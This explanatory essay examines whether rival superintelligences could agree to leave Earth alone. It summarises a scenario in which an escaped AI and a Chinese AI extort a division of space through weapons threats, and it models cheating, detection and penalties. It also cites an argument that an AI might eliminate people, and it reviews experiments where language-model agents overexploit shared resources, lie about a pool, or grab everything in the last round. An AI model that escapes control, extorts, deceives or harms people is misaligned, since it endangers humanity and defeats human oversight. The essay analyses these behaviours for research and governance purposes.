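AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, describes a similar bargain between three AIs. The American AI, Elara-3, largely shares its developers' goals. Deep-2 has great influence in China and over its military technology. Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer, and more than a dozen countries are using it. Neither Deep-2 nor Agent-4 cares about people.

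By December 2027 in the story, the world is close to war. Iran has attacked an American company's data center, and Russia and China have hinted at nuclear strikes if the United States doesn't stop its AI development. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect Elara-3 to pull far ahead of them because it has more computing power. In Powell's model, a side that expects to weaken like this may attack while it still can. Agent-4 and Deep-2 instead offer Elara-3 a settlement in which it can do as it likes with Earth if it shares the rest of the universe with them.

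Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and a stronger country behind it.

These terms are remarkably good for the weaker side. By Fearon's formula, a side with a 10 percent chance of winning could get 75 percent only if the damage war would do to its opponent equaled at least 65 percent of everything at stake. Elara-3 might consider war that damaging, because it wants to avoid the deaths and prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything. The people it represents might also care far more about Earth than about distant galaxies. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 have threatened to use their weapons if talks fail, so Elara-3 is conceding this much partly to prevent an attack, which makes the deal a mix of Coasean bargaining and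 extortion.

Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. The three AIs then design their own Consensus-1 to enforce both a public arms control treaty and their division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs want new chips that can't run anything else. Making enough of them will take nearly a year.

Until then, the treaty depends on much cruder measures. Governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new AIs. This badly disrupts the economy. The first new chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and by the end of the year most AI chips are running Consensus-1. A speed limit on AI development then replaces the ban. In the following decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for planets of their own, while people keep Earth and a quarter of space.

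Veld explains that the AIs now need an enforcer because Elara-3 might soon be strong enough to defeat both Agent-4 and Deep-2. Those two had been able to cooperate without an enforcer because neither could seize power alone. Veld compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept because it stops their neighbors from stealing.

Consensus-1 would also remove much of the reason to race by guaranteeing each AI a fixed share of space. Deep-2 could then leave Earth's industry to Elara-3 without worrying that Elara-3 would outgrow it.

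### What the happy ending depends on

People survive in Veld's scenario because Elara-3 values them and their planet. Veld assumes that giving an AI the intended goals is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, and is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. If a third indifferent AI had taken Elara-3's place, the three could have divided Earth along with everything else.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 also have to be willing to give Earth up. This is harder at the start, when all their computers and factories are on Earth, than in the long run. They spend years waiting for their share of space, which only a patient AI would do. An AI that wanted as much as possible within a decade would probably also ask for some of Earth's industry.

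An agreement requires every side to see war as a bad option. Kokotajlo, who helped choose the scenario's events, thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that there might have been a third world war. He finds the sudden upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, but he takes the story seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. People play the governments and the AIs in these exercises, so the results reflect what people find plausible more than what superintelligences would do.

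The months before Consensus-1 is ready may be the weakest part of the plan. Governments hope to keep undeclared chips below 5 percent of all AI computing power. But with 90 percent shut down, those chips could have half as much computing power as everything still running openly. They would also still have their fast connections, so their owner could train new AIs while everyone else had stopped.

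Consensus-1 also has to turn out as its designers intended. The AIs in the story are fairly, but not entirely, certain that it has. If they were wrong, they would have given control of most of the world's AI chips to something none of them wanted, and they might not be able to take it back.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. Nobody knows the real chances, and the conditions surely affect one another. A scenario can show how a deal might work without measuring how likely it is. Veld thinks the deal could also plausibly collapse into world war, and he chose the version in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, so its appearance in both scenarios isn't independent evidence that AIs would build such a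 system.

Readers of the AI Futures Project blog found other gaps. One pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to convince Elara-3 that they have dangerous weapons while keeping those weapons hidden. DiGiovanni and Clifton's method of conditional disclosure might solve this, but it requires binding commitments, which the AIs can't make before they have an enforcer. The same reader asked why other countries would trust a treaty in which the United States seemed to give up its lead for no clear reason. A different reader thought the scenario should have included a war over chip factories. Such a war could easily stop the plan, since Consensus-1 needs most of a year's production of new chips.

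A third reader argued that Consensus-1 would end human control even if it worked. A committee of people would officially be in charge, but it would approve the AI's decisions without understanding them. Losing control wouldn't necessarily endanger Earth, and might make its protection harder to undo.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder arrangement for states, in which each keeps its own AI agents, built to follow its instructions unless doing so would break a treaty. Rival superintelligences could similarly bind their own agents to stay off Earth. None would have to hand its resources to a joint successor, but they would have to check one another's agents for as long as the treaty lasted.

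## Watching Earth and punishing a breach

The AIs could also watch Earth itself. B may not be able to know what A's network will do next year, but it could detect a factory without relying on A's promises, because a factory gives off heat, uses up rock and has to send its products somewhere.

Large breaches would be easy to see. A plant that releases a gigawatt over a square kilometer adds about 1,000 watts per square meter, as much as the midday sun, even at night. Satellites with infrared cameras already detect gas flares and forest fires in the dark. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so a mine that produced a million tonnes a year would add a heap a kilometer square and some 100 meters high every year. Lifting 1,000 tonnes off Earth for good takes at least 63 terajoules, roughly what the Hiroshima bomb released. If collectors around the Sun blocked one percent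 of Earth's sunlight, the surface would eventually cool by well over one degree Celsius, but a good light meter would show the loss at once.

Small industrial plants could go undetected, especially under the sea. A gigawatt released into a cubic kilometer of seawater warms it by only 0.02 degrees a day, and currents carry the warm water away. Measuring the whole planet's heat wouldn't help much, because climate scientists know Earth's energy balance only to within a tenth of a watt per square meter at best. An error that size could conceal 50 terawatts of industry, nearly three times what humanity uses.

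Disguise may be a bigger problem than concealment. People would go on running their own factories, and if B secretly controlled one percent of them, it would have 180 gigawatts of industry that looked normal from orbit. Inspectors would have to find out who owned each plant and where its products went. Chips are light and valuable, so B could gain a lot from a few ordinary-looking launches.

### How quickly the victim has to respond

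Suppose A and B are equal and each doubles every 30 days. B secretly goes back to using Earth's factories, and A starts using Earth too some time later. By the formula for a one-sided pause, B ends up with 2/3 of everything if A takes 30 days to respond and about 0.506 if A takes one day. Keeping the deal would have given B 1/2 + e, so B does better by keeping it if e is above 1/6 in the first case or about 0.006 in the second. The table gives this threshold for other delays and doubling times.

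| Delay before the victim responds | Doubling every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| One day | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 7 days | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 30 days | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.014 |
| 90 days | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.043 |

The delay includes both the time A takes to notice the breach and the time it takes to get its own factories running. If A took one day to notice and ten more to bring machinery back, the threshold would be 0.06 instead of 0.006. A could keep idle factories on Earth to save those ten days, but B would want the same right, and idle factories would also let either side cheat faster.

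Fast responses make mistakes more likely. A volcano, a forest fire or a new steelworks could all look like a breach. If A's system had a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, and every alarm set off retaliation, Earth would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting through a century. Inspecting the site before retaliating would prevent most of these mistakes but would take time.

The 15-millisecond limit for an AI that values Earth at only a billionth of everything is impossible to meet, because light takes 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon.

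Slow cheating causes a different problem, because even an AI that cared a great deal about Earth would gain from it. If B hides factories that add a fraction x to its industry, and they grow as fast as the rest, its final share rises by about x/4. An extra one percent of industry would therefore win B a quarter of a percent of everything. A few hidden factories wouldn't make Earth uninhabitable, so B would still have the living planet too. But if both sides kept adding a little, the heat would build up as if they had never made a deal.

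### Punishing a breach without ruining Earth

If A can punish B only by using Earth too, it may not punish B at all. Suppose A values a living Earth at 0.1, on a scale where everything is worth 1, and B cheats for one day. A loses 0.006 from the breach and would lose another 0.1 by retaliating, so it would rather not retaliate. B can work this out and cheat again. It would take about 17 such breaches for A to lose as much as Earth is worth to it.

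A therefore needs a way to hurt B away from Earth. After one day of cheating, B's industry is 2.3 percent larger than A's, and A could restore the balance by destroying the excess on the Moon or among the asteroids. After 30 days, A would have to destroy half of B's industry. Even a strike on Earth could be fairly contained, since a one-tonne projectile arriving at escape velocity carries about as much energy as 15 tonnes of TNT, enough to wreck a building but not to damage the next town. But B would probably shoot back, and a war over thousands of sites scattered among cities would kill a great many people.

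Writers on space warfare disagree about whether attack or defense is easier. Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that better logistics and better tracking of objects give attackers the advantage. Townsend's *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* (2020) argues that the belief in easy attack is a misperception that drives states into an arms race by ruling out ways to reassure each other. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to defenders. All three are about today's satellites, so they offer little evidence about factories on the Moon.

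Over much longer distances, defense looks stronger. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an essay by Beren Millidge about wars between galaxies. An invasion fleet must carry fuel to slow down when it arrives. If reaching full speed takes ten tonnes at launch for each tonne that arrives, reaching full speed and then braking takes a hundred. While braking, the fleet would also point its exhaust at the defenders for thousands of years. Projectiles that never slow down avoid both problems, but they can only destroy a place, not occupy it.

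Neither easy attack nor easy defense is clearly better for Earth. If attack is easy, A can punish a breach, but B can also strike first. If defense is easy, B can keep what it gained by cheating, but A can safely live with a smaller share, so it has less reason to race. Goodman's argument also implies a problem for inspection, since tracking good enough to catch a cheat would also let each side target the other.

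### Deposits

A and B could each put up a deposit that they would lose if they broke the deal. Suppose that inspectors catch a breach with probability p and the cheater then forfeits a share F of everything. Hiding an extra fraction x of industry doesn't pay if

p × F > x/4

If x is one percent and the chance of being caught is one in ten, F would have to be at least 2.5 percent. Deposits could therefore deter the small breaches that retaliation can't, without anyone using force.

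A deposit of machines would soon be worthless, though. If A left one percent of its industry idle as a deposit for a year while the rest doubled every 30 days, the deposit would shrink to about two millionths of A's industry. The parties would need a deposit that kept its relative value, such as a claim on distant galaxies or a fixed share of each other's future output.

Someone also has to hold the deposits. If B held A's deposit, B could invent a breach and keep the deposit. If forfeited deposits went to nobody, B would gain nothing from a false accusation, but it would also have less reason to keep looking for real breaches. A joint enforcer like Consensus-1 could hold both deposits, but parties that had built one could have it guard Earth directly.

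### Newcomers who never signed

A superintelligence that appears after A and B have left Earth would not have agreed to protect the planet. If it started with one megawatt of industry and doubled every 30 days, it would need about two years to match the power humanity uses now. A and B would be vastly larger by then and could stop it easily, as long as they had kept some forces close to Earth and were still watching.

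People are the most likely source of newcomers. Soares gave this as a reason for an AI to get rid of people early, and it would apply to A and B even after a deal. A and B could prevent newcomers by controlling what people may build, which would protect Earth but leave people less free. Watching a few thousand data centers would probably take few resources for an AI that valued Earth at all. An indifferent AI that had signed only because A gave it something in return might prefer a more permanent solution, such as getting rid of people.

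If each new AI invited to join were paid to stay off Earth, as B and C were in the earlier example, anyone could collect more payments by creating more AIs. A and B could refuse to pay, but the newcomer would then need to fear them enough to stay away without payment.

### What makes a commons last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that those that lasted tended to share. The right-hand column applies these conditions to Earth.

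| Ostrom's condition | A deal between superintelligences |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what the resource is and who may use it | Clear for the ground, less so for sunlight, and newcomers keep changing the list of parties |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Likely, since physics sets the limits on heat and shade |
| Most people affected can help change the rules | True of the AIs, probably not of people |
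| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Likely, since rivals would watch each other |
| Penalties that start small and rise | Workable only if the parties find breaches quickly |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Likely |
| Outside authorities let the users govern themselves | Met, because no outside authority exists |
| Several levels of organization in large systems | Possible, with rules for Earth inside a treaty on space |

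One of Elinor Ostrom's cases is the Swiss village of Törbel. Under a rule from 1517, no farmer could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule. He kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to count the cows.

Small first penalties limit the damage from false accusations and keep offenders inside the arrangement. In a worked example, *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds a penalty of λk for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where k rises with each offense and can fade over time. Suppose B loses 0.02 of everything for its first breach, 0.04 for its second, and so on. If A responds within a day, a breach gains B only 0.006, so even the first penalty is enough. If A takes 30 days, the gain is 0.17, and B can break the deal eight times before the penalty exceeds the gain. Eight breaches would leave A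 with less than half a percent of everything, so a
 penalty large enough to deter B would come far too late.

Penalties also have to affect the agent that committed the breach. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes graduated sanctions for AI agents that edit a shared knowledge base, warns that deterrence may not work on agents that keep no memory and suffer little from a bad reputation. It also recommends technical limits, such as slowing an offender down or suspending its access. Superintelligences would remember their penalties, but one that could transfer its property to a new copy of itself might escape its bad record.

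The Törbel farmers Ostrom describes had reason to protect their pasture because they needed its grass every summer. A superintelligence that had moved into space might never need Earth again, so it might lack that reason.

### Antarctica

Antarctica is a closer match, because states have agreed to leave it alone instead of sharing what it produces. Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which covers the area south of 60°S. It reserves the region for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions.

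The Antarctic Treaty leaves the question of ownership open. No state gives up a claim by signing, none has to recognize anyone else's, and no one may make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. Nothing a state does in Antarctica during that time can strengthen its claim, so states have one less reason to hurry to build bases there. Two AIs that couldn't agree on who owned Earth could freeze their claims in the same way. But their main reason to hurry would be what the factories produced, and a clause about legal rights wouldn't change that.

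Inspection in Antarctica is unusually open. States with a vote at treaty meetings may appoint observers, who can go anywhere there at any time and enter any station, as well as ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading. These states may also inspect from the air. Every party must tell the others in advance about its expeditions and stations. Observers answer only to their own country's courts, so hosts can't deter a visit by threatening arrest. Superintelligences might find such visits harder to accept, because a machine sent by a rival could copy designs or leave something behind.

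The treaty contains no penalties. Parties are supposed to settle disputes peacefully, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if every party to the dispute agrees.

Before banning mining in Antarctica, governments spent six years negotiating rules to allow it, which they adopted in 1988. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, Australia announced in May 1989 that it wouldn't sign them, and France joined it that August in calling for a ban. The parties then negotiated a ban in under a year and adopted it in October 1991. It took effect in 1998 and covers all mineral activity except scientific research.

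The ban has no end date, though many people believe it expires in 2048. Until 2048, every voting state would have to agree to lift it. After that, any of them can call a review conference, where a majority could propose lifting the ban if it included three quarters of the states that had a vote in 1991. Three quarters of the voting states, including all of the 1991 group, would then have to ratify the change, and a legal regime for controlling mining would already have to be in force.

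With many parties, one AI that holds out for better terms can prevent a deal and leave Earth open to industry. In Antarctica, a single refusal protected the continent, because the mining rules needed the consent of every state with a claim. A unanimity rule favors whatever happens if nobody agrees. So if the AIs agreed even temporarily to stay off Earth, and reopening it needed everyone's consent, one AI that wanted Earth protected could keep it closed.

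The right to withdraw could undo this. Under the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, if a review conference proposes a change that isn't in force within two years, any party may give notice and withdraw two years later. Two years is about the time it takes to plan a large mine, but an economy that doubled every 30 days would grow 20 million times over in that period. Still, giving notice would warn rivals, who could return to Earth on the same day as the withdrawing party. That party would gain no advantage over them, though Earth would still be unprotected if they all returned.

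States have complied with the Antarctic Treaty for more than 60 years, but they have had little reason to break it. Ice about two kilometers thick covers nearly all of Antarctica, the sea around it freezes every winter, and the same minerals are cheaper to mine almost anywhere else. Earth, by contrast, would be the easiest place for an AI to start mining. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can write workable rules about claims and inspection, but weak evidence that they would follow those rules when they could gain by breaking them.

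Whaling in the same ocean was profitable, and states cheated. In the decades after the Second World War, Soviet fleets killed about 180,000 whales, many of them in Antarctic waters, without reporting them to the International Whaling Commission. The commission had catch limits throughout this period, but it did not put international observers on the factory ships until 1972.

### The Outer Space Treaty

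The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers the places the AIs would move to. It bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming, using or occupying it. States can visit each other's stations on the Moon if they give reasonable notice and allow visits in return. This right is weaker than the Antarctic right to visit at any time.

The Outer Space Treaty doesn't say who owns a rock once somebody has dug it up. The 1979 Moon Agreement declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for an international regime to govern mining, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, state that extraction isn't in itself appropriation. Russian officials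 have objected. A ban on owning Earth would leave AIs the same loophole, so a deal would have to forbid them from using the planet, whoever owned it.

The dispute also affects whether the AIs would leave Earth willingly. If nobody knew who could keep the Moon's metal, each AI would have to get there first to win it, and would want Earth's factories to help.

### Language models sharing a fishery

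Researchers have also tested whether AI systems can protect a shared resource. The first well-known experiment was GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. Two other versions, with a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

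Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the shared resource going for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Many smaller models ruined it in the first month. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined the group after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3 percent. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

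Holding back is easier in GovSim than it would be with Earth, because even a selfish agent wants fish to catch next month. GovSim's agents are also copies of one model, while rival superintelligences would have different goals.

Most later models manage this kind of sharing well when they have equal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) ran a similar game with four agents and a pool of $120 that doubles each round. In some versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take at most $30 a round like everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything that is left. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds. Each figure is based on five runs.

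| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a king cut the survival rate by an average of 72.7 percent across the eleven models Borah tested. Capping what the strongest agent could take made the pool last longer. It lasted about eight rounds with a boss, whose take was capped, and between four and five with a king. This suggests that a deal over Earth would be safest while the AIs were about equally strong, and that it should limit what any of them can do, whatever they intend.

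In a separate test, o4-mini recognized every false announcement about the size of the pool, yet its groups still collapsed in every run with a lying king. The other agents could not punish the king or stop it from taking what was left. Inspectors on Earth would be equally useless if nobody could act on their reports.

GPT-4o's kings also took about $15 a round until the eleventh, then about $75 in the twelfth and last, reasoning that they no longer needed to preserve the pool. A deal over Earth needn't have a last round, but an AI that expected to leave the Solar System for good, or to lose the next war, might act as if it were in one.

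Group size also matters. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and public-spirited strategies as computer code, then simulated users who copied whoever was earning more. When groups of 4 shared a resource, the population ended up with 91 percent of the best possible result, compared with 15 percent for groups of 64. Unlike these strategies, superintelligences could presumably communicate and tell who had cheated, but the result fits the experience with treaties that a few parties cooperate more easily than many.

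Models that can't communicate may still do better if they reason the same way about who should do what. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had agents in GovSim work out how to divide the task from the situation and their public roles. Their total catch was 400, compared with 207 when each agent tried to predict the others. The method relies on the agents thinking alike, so it would help copies of one AI more than unrelated AIs.

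### Whether models will punish each other

Experiments on punishment are less encouraging. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round to keep or put into a common fund. They increased the fund by 60 percent and split it equally. Agents could join a group whose members could pay one token to take three from another agent or give another agent one. People in a similar experiment contributed about 18 tokens on average and punished more than they rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly 19 but almost never punished. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, contributed about 5 and free-rode 69 percent of the time. In Borah's experiment, o3 also reasoned at length but never ruined the pool when power was equal, which suggests that reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation.

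Models also seem to avoid punishment when they write the rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), an outside program that searched for good rules found one that required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than 10. Agents who debated their own rules preferred ones that cost the enforcer nothing, such as a minimum contribution of one percent of wealth, which no one in the simulation enforced.

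Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents in GovSim write laws as short programs and vote on which to adopt. With eight models and 40 runs in each condition, groups got through 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs with laws and 52.5 percent without. After accounting for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. In a harsher version, where the lake couldn't feed all five agents, laws raised survival only from zero to 2.5 percent. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares what groups of models do with what a single planner could achieve, which helps distinguish failures of cooperation from shortages like this one.

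The agents in Rehm's harsh version often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could eat, then voted the proposal down. A starting reserve of 100 units raised survival to 27.5 percent, mostly because the agents shared it out and no longer had to expel anyone. In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on different forms of one expulsion law. It passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent it would immediately remove, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in some future crisis. These agents were voting on whom to sacrifice, not on how to punish a cheat, and they were far weaker than a superintelligence. But if the pattern carried over, AIs would find it easiest to agree on harsh penalties at the start, before any of them knew which one would be punished.
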